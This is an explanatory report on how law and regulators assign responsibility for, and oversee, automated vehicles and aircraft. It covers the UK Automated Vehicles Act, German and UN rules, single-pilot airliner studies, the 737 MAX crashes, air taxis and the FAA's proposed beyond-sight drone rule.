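
With driver assistance, the person at the wheel is responsible for running the red light, just as if they had been steering. Police can also consider charges of careless or dangerous driving. The cyclist claims against the driver, and the driver's insurer pays. The cyclist could also sue the carmaker, as the Benavides family did in Florida, but would have to prove that the car was defective. Nobody has a duty under the Act to examine the software, because the car is not an authorised automated vehicle.

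Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drove. They can still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed, or of switching on the self-driving feature when the car was obviously in a dangerous state. They lose this protection if they tampered with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised limits, or if a takeover request had already expired.

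The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate people or pay a fine. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that compensation can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Those eligible include people carrying out public duties on the road, so a fire brigade delayed by a stuck taxi, as one was in San Francisco, could receive compensation.

The cyclist's main source of money is the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. It works in three steps:

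1. The cyclist shows that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. There is no need to prove that anyone was negligent.
2. The car's insurer pays, less a reduction if the cyclist was partly to blame.
3. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

The insurer has to pay the cyclist even if the car's owner neglected to install a safety-critical software update, though it may be able to recover the money from the owner. This is sensible because an insurer is much better able than an injured cyclist to fight a carmaker over software. But somebody still has to establish that the car was driving itself. The government has acknowledged that insurers will need the vehicle's data for this, according to the law firm Kennedys (2024). The insurer's duty has been law since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the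 government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The 2024 Act will replace that list with its own authorisations.

The transport secretary must have arrangements for finding incidents like this one, establishing their causes and deciding whether to penalise the company. Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also creates inspectors, modelled on Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators, who look for causes without assigning blame. They can choose which incidents to investigate and can interview a witness before the police do, even if that witness is a suspect.

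When a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a passenger has no more responsibility than someone on a bus. The operator must detect and respond to a collision. The self-driving entity faces the penalties for running a red light unless the operator's breach of its own duties "wholly caused" the infraction. That exception looks narrow, because even in a case like the Austin school bus, where a remote agent gave the wrong answer, a British regulator would probably find that the software had contributed because it needed the agent's input.

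The government can also require a company to produce staff for interview, including those with no other connection to the United Kingdom, which would cover remote agents in the Philippines. A company that sends out an empty car without authorisation or a licensed operator commits a crime. The maximum penalty is five years in prison if the car seriously injures someone and life in prison if it kills someone.

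### False and missing safety information

For companies that follow the authorisation process, the harshest penalties are for giving the government misleading information relevant to safety, or withholding safety information that the rules require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 if the offence hid a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

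In the red-light example, suppose the company's tests had shown that its software misread temporary traffic lights at roadworks, and the company left those results out of its application. If the car then ran a temporary light and hit the cyclist, the longer sentence could apply, but only the shorter one could if the car ran an ordinary light because of an unrelated fault.

A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The government can require a company to name someone responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty too, but each has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

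The heaviest penalties are rightly for withholding information, because a regulator that does not watch the cars depends on what companies disclose. These offences could cover conduct like Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash. But withholding information is an offence only if the company was required to provide it, and the government has yet to write most of those requirements.

### The takeover request

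The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the time allowed for it a "transition period". The request must be perceptible to anyone who could legally be in charge, including disabled users. The period must be long enough for them to prepare and take control, and the car must drive safely and legally until the period ends. It must then give a second alert and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

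The Act does not specify how many seconds a user has to take back control. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows at least ten, which the Department for Transport described as a de facto international benchmark. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 1,000 feet in that time. Ten seconds is comfortably longer than the average takeover time in experiments, but a user who has been watching a film has to work out what is happening on the road. The department has asked whether the law should set a minimum and whether users should have training.

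Once the period ends, the user answers for the driving even if they have not touched the wheel, with two exceptions. If the user has collapsed and the car fails to handle this safely, the user stays immune from prosecution for what the car does. The user also stays immune if the car hands over control so late that a careful driver could not have prevented the offence. For example, the user would probably not be convicted if the car returned control one second before reaching a red light.

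However, people who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge of a self-driving car and that the period had not expired. Their best evidence will be the car's records, which may be held by a company that would prefer the claim to fail. Ministers could reduce this problem by giving users a right to those records.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its road traffic law in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Where Britain will license a company to oversee such journeys, Germany requires a human being whom the law calls the technical supervisor. That person must be able to:

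- switch off the vehicle's self-driving function;
- decide whether to permit a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes;
- interpret the vehicle's signals about its own condition and act on them;
- contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop.

The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

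German law sets out what happens when a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as when a traffic light is stuck on red. The vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to allow it, but the vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

If the vehicle had instead run a working red light without requesting approval, a supervisor who was not required to watch would have done nothing wrong. The vehicle's insurer would pay the cyclist, because German law already makes the registered keeper liable even when not at fault. If the supervisor had approved the manoeuvre, prosecutors could examine that decision.

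Naming a person makes it clear who took a particular decision, but the supervisor may be blamed for the failure of an employer who assigned too many vehicles. German law limits this risk by requiring the vehicle's keeper to ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. Britain places responsibility more directly on the organisation that decides how many staff to employ, but the government has not yet said what those staff must be able to do.

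### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though its members include the United States, China and Japan. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* called the regulations the first global ones for fully autonomous driving. Like the British Act, they require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

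The regulations rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on four kinds of evidence from the manufacturer, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) and its companion document, UNECE's *ADS* (2026):

- **A safety management system** is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors check it.
- **A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.
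- **Testing** has to combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible.
- **Monitoring and reporting** continue after the cars go on sale, and each car must store data that investigators can use.

In a safety case, a manufacturer would support the claim that a car will stop at red lights by dividing it into smaller claims, for example that the cameras can read a signal in low sun, that the car brakes in time, and that it stops if it cannot tell the colour. Each needs its own evidence, such as simulated junctions or track tests with partly hidden lights. The manufacturer also has to state its assumptions, such as that the car's map shows every traffic light. Temporary lights would make that assumption false, and reports from the road should reveal any cases the company missed.

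A good safety case would have required Uber's engineers to defend their software's assumptions about where people cross the road, and an audit would have shown that the company had no safety department. This kind of oversight covers every car with the same software, but it happens mostly before the trip, in the company's offices, and cannot stop an individual car at a red light.

A safety case also depends on a sceptical reader. Britain learned this after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Fixed tests have a different weakness, since a company can design its software to pass them. Regulators need both safety cases and fixed tests, especially for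 takeover requests, where the draft UN rule set no minimum time and left each manufacturer to justify its own.

The two regulations have similar content but take legal effect differently. One, numbered 185 in the final draft, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include Britain, Japan and the EU countries. Governments that apply this regulation approve vehicle types before sale and accept one another's approvals. UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, but the agreement normally gives members six months to object, so early 2027 is more likely. The other comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It binds manufacturers only after a country puts it into national law. Countries that voted for it must begin that process but can decide against adopting it. US officials planned to seek public comment, and China is preparing a more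 detailed national rule.

Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI affects animals, wants the regulation to count animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, but they agreed to discuss the proposal further. The draft already lists animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so the change might affect manufacturers' duties more than what their cars can detect.

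In Britain, approval under the UN regulation would help a manufacturer sell a car, but responsibility for the driving would change only if the car were separately authorised under the 2024 Act.

### London's taxis and the unfinished rules

British governments have repeatedly been too optimistic about dates. When Parliament passed the 2018 Act, the target was to have fully self-driving cars on the roads by 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*. After the 2024 Act, Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) predicted that they would probably arrive by 2026. The target for putting the whole Act into effect is now 2027, according to Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare. The government's call for evidence on the detailed rules closed only in March 2026.

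To let companies start sooner, the government brought forward the part of the Act that creates permits for taxi and bus services. Applications opened on 22 May 2026, and the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026) said that passengers might be able to book trips later that year. The permits allow trials with or without a driver, and the results will inform the full rules. In London, a company also needs consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

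Waymo had planned to launch a driverless service in London in September, according to Philenews' *Ρομποτικά ταξί χωρίς οδηγό στο Λονδίνο από τον Σεπτέμβριο*, which cited the BBC. The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* reported that Waymo was still testing there in August and aiming to launch before the end of the year. It also reported that the Chinese company Baidu expected to open to the public in 2027.

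Uber and Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, avoided the wait by using an older law. They began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars with ordinary private hire licences (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. When the service began, no company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. Transport for London approved up to 15 of the cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

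If one of these cars ran a red light, the driver would answer for it, much as with driver assistance. The driver's legal position is close to that of Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, though Wayve and Uber may well supervise their drivers better than Uber supervised her. The full Act would not change this, because a car is not travelling autonomously while someone monitors the road in order to intervene immediately. The delay has therefore led companies to start by having people monitor the cars, a job people do badly. Wayve plans to remove the driver later, in cars that Nissan will build.

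In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), members of the London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. They want the government to let Transport for London license driverless passenger services. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, told the committee he questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted in a driverless car. Under the Act, the licensed operator would have to respond to such problems, but the government has not yet written the rules for this.

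## Airliners with one pilot and air taxis with none

An airliner's autopilot does nearly all the steering in cruise, but two pilots must still be at the controls. The European Union requires this of airlines for every jet and for any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the 1950s, cockpits held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better equipment gradually replaced the last three. Aircraft makers now want to reduce the crew further, beginning with the cruise phase.

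### What the second pilot does

One pilot flies, which in cruise mostly means managing the autopilot. The other talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and watches what the first is doing. This cross-checking catches slips such as an altitude typed with two digits swapped.

The second pilot also shares the work when something breaks. After an engine fire over the ocean, someone has to fly the aircraft, find the right procedure, choose an airport, check its weather and talk to controllers and cabin crew. One person would struggle to do all of this at once. If one pilot collapses, the other can land the aircraft.

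### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for permission to fly with one pilot at the controls during cruise, Travel Tomorrow reported. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing and would take turns leaving to rest during cruise. EASA calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". A later step would be to use a single pilot for the whole flight.

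EU guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can sleep in turns. If one pilot could fly alone during cruise, two pilots could each rest for two hours or more at a time, and a flight that now needs three pilots would need only two.

Analysts at the bank UBS gave a much larger estimate in 2017, that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. That estimate is of little use for judging one-pilot cruise, which does not reduce the crew on short flights.

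The expected dates for one-pilot flying have slipped repeatedly. According to Forbes BiH, Airbus said in 2017 that some of its aircraft would have the technology by 2025, and its Project Connect with Cathay Pacific aimed for the same year. AVweb, citing Reuters, reported in *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* that EASA had ruled out one-pilot airliners by 2030 but was considering allowing one pilot during cruise from 2027. In January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

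### The European study

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether one-pilot cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. They listed situations a crew may face, from a routine radio call to a fire, and compared how two pilots handle each with how a single pilot would. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment tested the effects of sleep, fatigue and boredom on crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. In the other, crews in an A350 simulator dealt with normal flight and with failures while one pilot was away.

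In one result that favoured the makers, A320 simulator crews who had just cut short a rest period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had stayed together. But few crews took part, and the fire began only after the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how crews would handle a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep.

The pilot left alone was a bigger worry. In 80% of the A320 crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also said they were bored, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about watching reliable machines.

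A pilot woken to help may be groggy at first. Earlier research suggests that this grogginess, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure required the woken pilot to stay away from the controls and out of decisions for a fixed time, but most participants in the A350 simulator found this hard to follow. They thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to stay out of an emergency. The crew must then either leave one pilot to cope alone or involve another who may not be thinking clearly.

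A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds afterward. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. If the pilot at the controls was also slow, both could be incapacitated.

Cross-checking also mattered in the A350 simulator. A lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Pilots who ended the one-pilot period early, when they saw that the passenger might get worse, had less work than those who waited.

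Toilet breaks were also an obstacle. The trial periods lasted 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, so an urgent need to go could leave the controls to someone who has only just woken up.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that one-pilot cruise is more dangerous, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems meant to replace the second pilot. But it is reasonable to expect manufacturers to supply that evidence when they want to remove a safeguard that works.

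The study also expected little economic benefit because it assumed that the limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would then pay for new equipment and training and get almost nothing back. That assumption rules out the main attraction for airlines, flying longer routes with only two pilots, which would require changing those limits.

EASA said the result matched its expectations. It redirected its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors alertness in aircraft still flown by two pilots. Experience with these cockpits could later support a case for one-pilot cruise. Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that ambitious automation such as Airbus's Dragonfly project may stay at the research stage for years. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 EASA was moving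 towards specific requirements for AI in areas including the cockpit.

### The makers and the unions

Airbus argues that its new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Supporters add that there are too few pilots, that a bed gives better rest than a cockpit seat, and that airlines could require pilots who fly alone to have more experience and better health.

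The best argument for one-pilot cruise is that one pilot already takes charge while the other naps beside them, without any of the proposed equipment. But a nap lasts at most 45 minutes, and the napping pilot is usually within reach. During one-pilot cruise, the resting pilot could be away for more than three times as long and might have to get past a disruptive passenger to return. If anything, the comparison is a reason to put better monitoring in today's cockpits.

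Pilots' unions accept more automation as long as there are still two pilots. In a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, the international pilots' federation IFALPA argued that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Tony Lucas, a Qantas captain who heads an Australian pilots' union, warned that when things go wrong in the air, they go wrong quickly. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, took the study to mean that the idea had stalled for now. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the study supported most of the unions' specific worries.

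Some evidence comes from smaller jets. On 28 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it would stop letting single pilots fly certain older Cessna Citations designed for two (National Law Review, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, 2026). When flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of related Citations in a lighter certification category. The other Citations were also flown by one pilot, so the comparison does not measure what a second pilot adds. The FAA also found poor training and falsified records, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the higher accident rate is a warning against removing a pilot from a cockpit designed for two.

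### The 1% rule

Aviation doctors have a rough calculation for deciding whether a pilot is healthy enough to fly an airliner. Under the "1% rule", they accept a pilot whose chance of sudden incapacity is no more than 1% a year. That sounds alarmingly high for someone flying 200 people, but the second pilot makes it acceptable:

- A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1% yearly risk is 0.01 ÷ 8,760, or about one in a million per hour.
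- The rule assumes a one-hour flight on which only the first and last three minutes are critical. That is 6 ÷ 60, or one-tenth of the flight.
- It assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely in one of every 100 cases of incapacity during those minutes.
- The risk of a crash is therefore 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, or one in a billion per hour.

This matches a target set in the 1980s. The rule's developers aimed for no more than one fatal accident from any cause in ten million flying hours, and allowed medical incapacity to cause 1% of fatal accidents. The assumption about the second pilot is cautious, because in simulator trials where one pilot became incapacitated and nothing else went wrong, the other failed to save the aircraft only once in 400 cases.

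An ICAO seminar presentation combined the last two fractions and concluded that a second pilot cuts the risk from pilot incapacity by a factor of 1,000. ALPA, the US pilots' union, uses the same figure to argue against one-pilot cruise in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025). The factor fits an aircraft with no second pilot and no automation able to save it. It overstates how much safety one-pilot cruise would lose, because the second pilot is asleep on board and the autopilot can usually hold the aircraft steady.

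The calculation shows how reliable the machine would have to be on a flight with only one pilot. If *p* is the chance that the machine fails to save the flight after the pilot collapses, the crash risk is one in a million times *p* per hour, so *p* can be no more than one in 1,000. If the machine matched the rule's second pilot and failed once in 100 times during the critical minutes, which make up a tenth of the flight, those failures would use up the whole allowance, and the machine could never fail during the rest of the flight.

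One-pilot cruise is easier because the machine only has to keep the aircraft safe and get the other pilot back to the controls. But the rule treats cruise as free of risk on the assumption that a second pilot is awake. Once that pilot is asleep, the same limit of about one failure in 1,000 applies to the handover.

The rule also covers only medical incapacity, but the pilots surveyed for the European study mentioned fatigue most often. If a lone pilot fell asleep once every 1,000 hours, this would be 1,000 times as frequent as a medical collapse. An alarm could wake most sleeping pilots, but only if the aircraft detected that they were asleep.

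The table sets out the second pilot's jobs in cruise and what Rutten and colleagues found about replacing them.

| The second pilot's job | What a machine would have to do | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a colleague is ill or drowsy | Detect even subtle incapacity in about 90 seconds, the average for a human colleague in one simulation | No single instrument can detect every form of it |
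| Take over the flying | Keep the aircraft safe until the resting pilot is ready | The autopilot must keep working after a failure |
| Check decisions | Catch a wrong airport or procedure | Possible only for some predictable tasks |
| Share the work | Guide the pilot through procedures and calculate the effects of a failure | A complex failure sometimes produced a high workload |

Regular visits from cabin crew could help with the first job, but a check every 15 minutes may come too late, and cargo aircraft have no cabin crew.

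### The 737 MAX and the pilot's response

Under the 1% rule, one pilot backs up another. Aircraft designers also rely on pilots to back up machines, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of misjudging how pilots will respond.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when one sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the high reading continued.

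Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the company, following FAA guidance, assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and take "immediate action" to correct it. On that basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

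Boeing's simulator tests were also too simple. Engineers moved the tail as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. In a real failure, the sensor also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column violently, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

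Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as Boeing expected crews to do. But the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and they had to pull hard to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they turned the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

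Boeing had said that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure, according to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots on the same aircraft had the same failure, cut off the motor after several activations and completed the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit may have helped them. The NTSB found that neither this crew nor the two accident crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which the NTSB left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

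The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could produce, and regulators to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also asked for systems that tell a crew which problem to deal with first. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the MAX began returning to service in late 2020. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes a new task to bring the alerting systems of large aircraft already in use closer to the current standard.

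Both accident flights had two pilots at the controls, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. But a lone pilot would have had to hold the column, search for the procedure and talk to controllers without help. Manufacturers who want only one pilot in the cockpit during cruise expect that pilot to recognise trouble and call the other one back. They would need to test this with all the alarms sounding and a pilot who has been sitting alone for two hours.

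### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

An airliner with one pilot would also need to land itself if that pilot collapsed. Some small aircraft can already do this. Garmin, an American electronics company, introduced its emergency Autoland system in 2019, mainly so that passengers could survive if their only pilot fell ill. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

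Garmin's Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers aboard. Autoland started automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver, FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported.

Autoland broadcast automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, they could have switched it off but chose to let it continue, which their company called a "conservative judgment". They were on the loop throughout the landing, ready to intervene.

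The landing was impressive but a poor test of the problem that the European study identified. The system wrongly reported that the crew were incapacitated, although acting on that mistake did no harm. Healthy pilots were also watching and could have intervened in ways that passengers alone could not. One success is very little evidence of reliability. Garmin would need about 3,000 successful landings in a row to show with 95% confidence that Autoland fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. Most of these could be realistic tests, but an airliner would need separate tests because it is heavier, needs a longer runway and has more systems that can fail.

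### EHang and Wisk

Some companies have chosen from the start to develop air taxis that fly without a pilot. These are small electric aircraft that take off vertically, and because they carry passengers, the rules for small commercial drones do not cover them.

EHang, a Chinese company based in Guangzhou, has gone furthest with pilotless air taxis. In October 2023 China's aviation regulator certified its EH216-S, a passenger drone with 16 propellers, two seats and no passenger controls. It can fly for at most about 25 minutes. In March 2025 the regulator licensed two operators, an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in the city of Hefei, to carry paying passengers, beginning with sightseeing flights.

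Those flights still need people on the ground. Staff inspect the aircraft, check the weather, seat the passengers and prepare a fixed route. Others monitor the flight from a command centre over a mobile network and can end it early. Nobody steers in normal flight, so the staff there supervise the aircraft rather than pilot it remotely. If the link fails, the aircraft has to reach a landing place by itself.

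Wisk, a Californian company owned by Boeing, is developing an aircraft with four passenger seats and no pilot on board. The current design first flew in December 2025, and Wisk hopes to start carrying passengers around the end of the decade. It is still seeking FAA certification for the aircraft, which would be its first product, whereas most of its American rivals plan to start with piloted aircraft.

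Wisk has proposed having each ground supervisor oversee up to three aircraft. Waymo has 43 cars per remote agent, but an air taxi cannot stop and wait for an answer as a car can, and hovering drains its battery quickly. Automation therefore has to handle anything urgent, while the supervisor makes decisions that can wait, such as whether to divert because a landing pad has closed.

Moving the supervisor to the ground solves part of the incapacity problem. If a supervisor faints, a colleague who is already awake at the next desk can take over, probably within seconds. But the passengers then depend much more on the software and the data link.

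The makers of air taxis also have an easier task than Airbus in some respects. A sightseeing drone can fly one short, surveyed route and stay on the ground in bad weather. An airliner over the Atlantic may be hours from a runway when a storm closes its destination. China's approval of the EH216-S is therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept a passenger aircraft without a pilot under narrow operating limits, but weak evidence for removing a pilot from a long-haul jet.

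## The US rule for drones flown beyond the operator's sight

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, known as Part 108, that would let companies fly drones, including delivery drones, far beyond the sight of any employee. The staff overseeing the flights would not need a pilot certificate, whereas a regulator has closely examined the people on the ground who oversee an air taxi with no pilot on board. The company would hold the permission to fly and be responsible for the flight. As of 4 December 2026 the FAA had not published the final rule, so the terms may still change.

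### One pilot and one drone in sight

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, which the FAA adopted in 2016 for drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Every flight has a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate and has final authority over the flight. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout, may fly only one at a time, normally stays below 400 feet and gives way to all other aircraft.

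The certificate is fairly easy to get. Applicants take a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but no flying test, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2016) requires no medical certificate.

Part 107 already allows a good deal of automation. Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* explains that a drone may follow a stored flight plan, provided the pilot can change its route or height or tell it to land immediately. If the control link drops, the drone continues its programmed flight or returns home. The pilot can't steer it then, but can still see where it is going and warn people nearby.

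The FAA can waive the sight rule, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies therefore get an air carrier certificate under Part 135, rules written for small charter airlines, and ask for exemptions from the parts that make no sense for an aircraft with no one aboard. Seven drone operators held such a certificate by the end of 2025, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

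### The 2015 deadline

In a 2012 law, Congress told the FAA to integrate civilian drones safely into US airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes how, until then, section 333 of that law let the transportation secretary decide whether "certain unmanned aircraft systems" could fly safely. The FAA began granting exemptions under that section in 2014, one operator at a time.

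The FAA finished Part 107 nine months after the deadline, and the rule covered only drones flown within the operator's sight. On its page about *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, the agency still describes itself as working "toward full integration".

As with its targets for uncrewed combat vehicles, Congress had set a date before anyone had solved the main technical problem, which was how to avoid collisions when the operator can't see the drone. Pilots have always avoided collisions partly by looking out of the window. A remote pilot can watch the sky around a nearby drone, but a drone ten miles away needs another way to detect other aircraft.

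Congress tried again in 2024, giving the FAA four months to propose a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost a year. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reported that in June 2025 the White House ordered a final rule within nine months. The FAA also missed that deadline.

### How delivery companies staff their flights now

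Alphabet's Wing and Zipline, two drone delivery companies, divide the work in much the same way. People at the launch site load packages and maintain the drones. The software plans the route, flies it and lowers the package to the ground. Remote pilots in an operations centre watch several drones on a map and can tell one to turn back or land, but they don't steer.

Until 2023, companies often also had to post observers along the route to look for other aircraft, which made otherwise cheap deliveries expensive. That year the FAA began to let some companies, including Zipline, use technology instead. Zipline's aircraft carry microphones that detect the sound of approaching engines. In 2024 the FAA let Wing and Zipline fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers, using software that exchanges their planned routes and keeps the routes from crossing.

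The FAA sets the number of drones per pilot in each company's approval, so no single ratio applies to the industry. The ratio greatly affects cost because it determines how many pilots a company needs. Under Part 107's basic rule, 100 drones in the air need 100 pilots, but if each person could watch 20, five would be enough. The ratio covers only the people monitoring the drones. A company also needs people to load, charge, inspect and repair them, and to retrieve any that land away from their base. Similarly, a Predator's pilot and sensor operator are only a small part of the staff it requires.

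### What Part 108 would change

The FAA (2025) presented the proposal as a "predictable and clear pathway" to routine flights, replacing case-by-case permission. It covers deliveries, farming, surveying, public services, training, testing and recreation. It does not let drones carry people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework*, 2025).

| | Part 107 | Part 108 as proposed |
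|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the flight | The remote pilot in command | Mainly the company |
| Who needs FAA permission | The pilot | The company |
| Distance | Within sight | Beyond sight, in an approved area |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA waives the rule | As many as the person can manage safely |
| Maximum weight | Under 55 pounds | Up to 1,320 pounds for some uses |
| Other aircraft | The drone always gives way | The drone gives way to aircraft that broadcast their position, and to all aircraft in some places |

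A company would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would be for smaller, less risky operations, and the FAA could issue them quickly. DRONELIFE reported that a permit would cover up to 100 delivery drones, or 25 for most other commercial uses. A company wanting to fly more would need a certificate, which involves closer review and more inspections. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, as carmakers do under the new UN regulations.

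The proposed rule would replace the remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, including staff training. A flight coordinator would watch the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring read the proposal as requiring a supervisor in every case and coordinators "as needed" (*Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*).

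The coordinator's job resembles a pilot's, but with much less control over the aircraft. A coordinator would give simple commands, such as holding position, changing route or landing, and leave the flying to the software. This avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described, because nobody would have to take over by hand with faded skills. But if none of the available commands suited the situation, the coordinator could do nothing.

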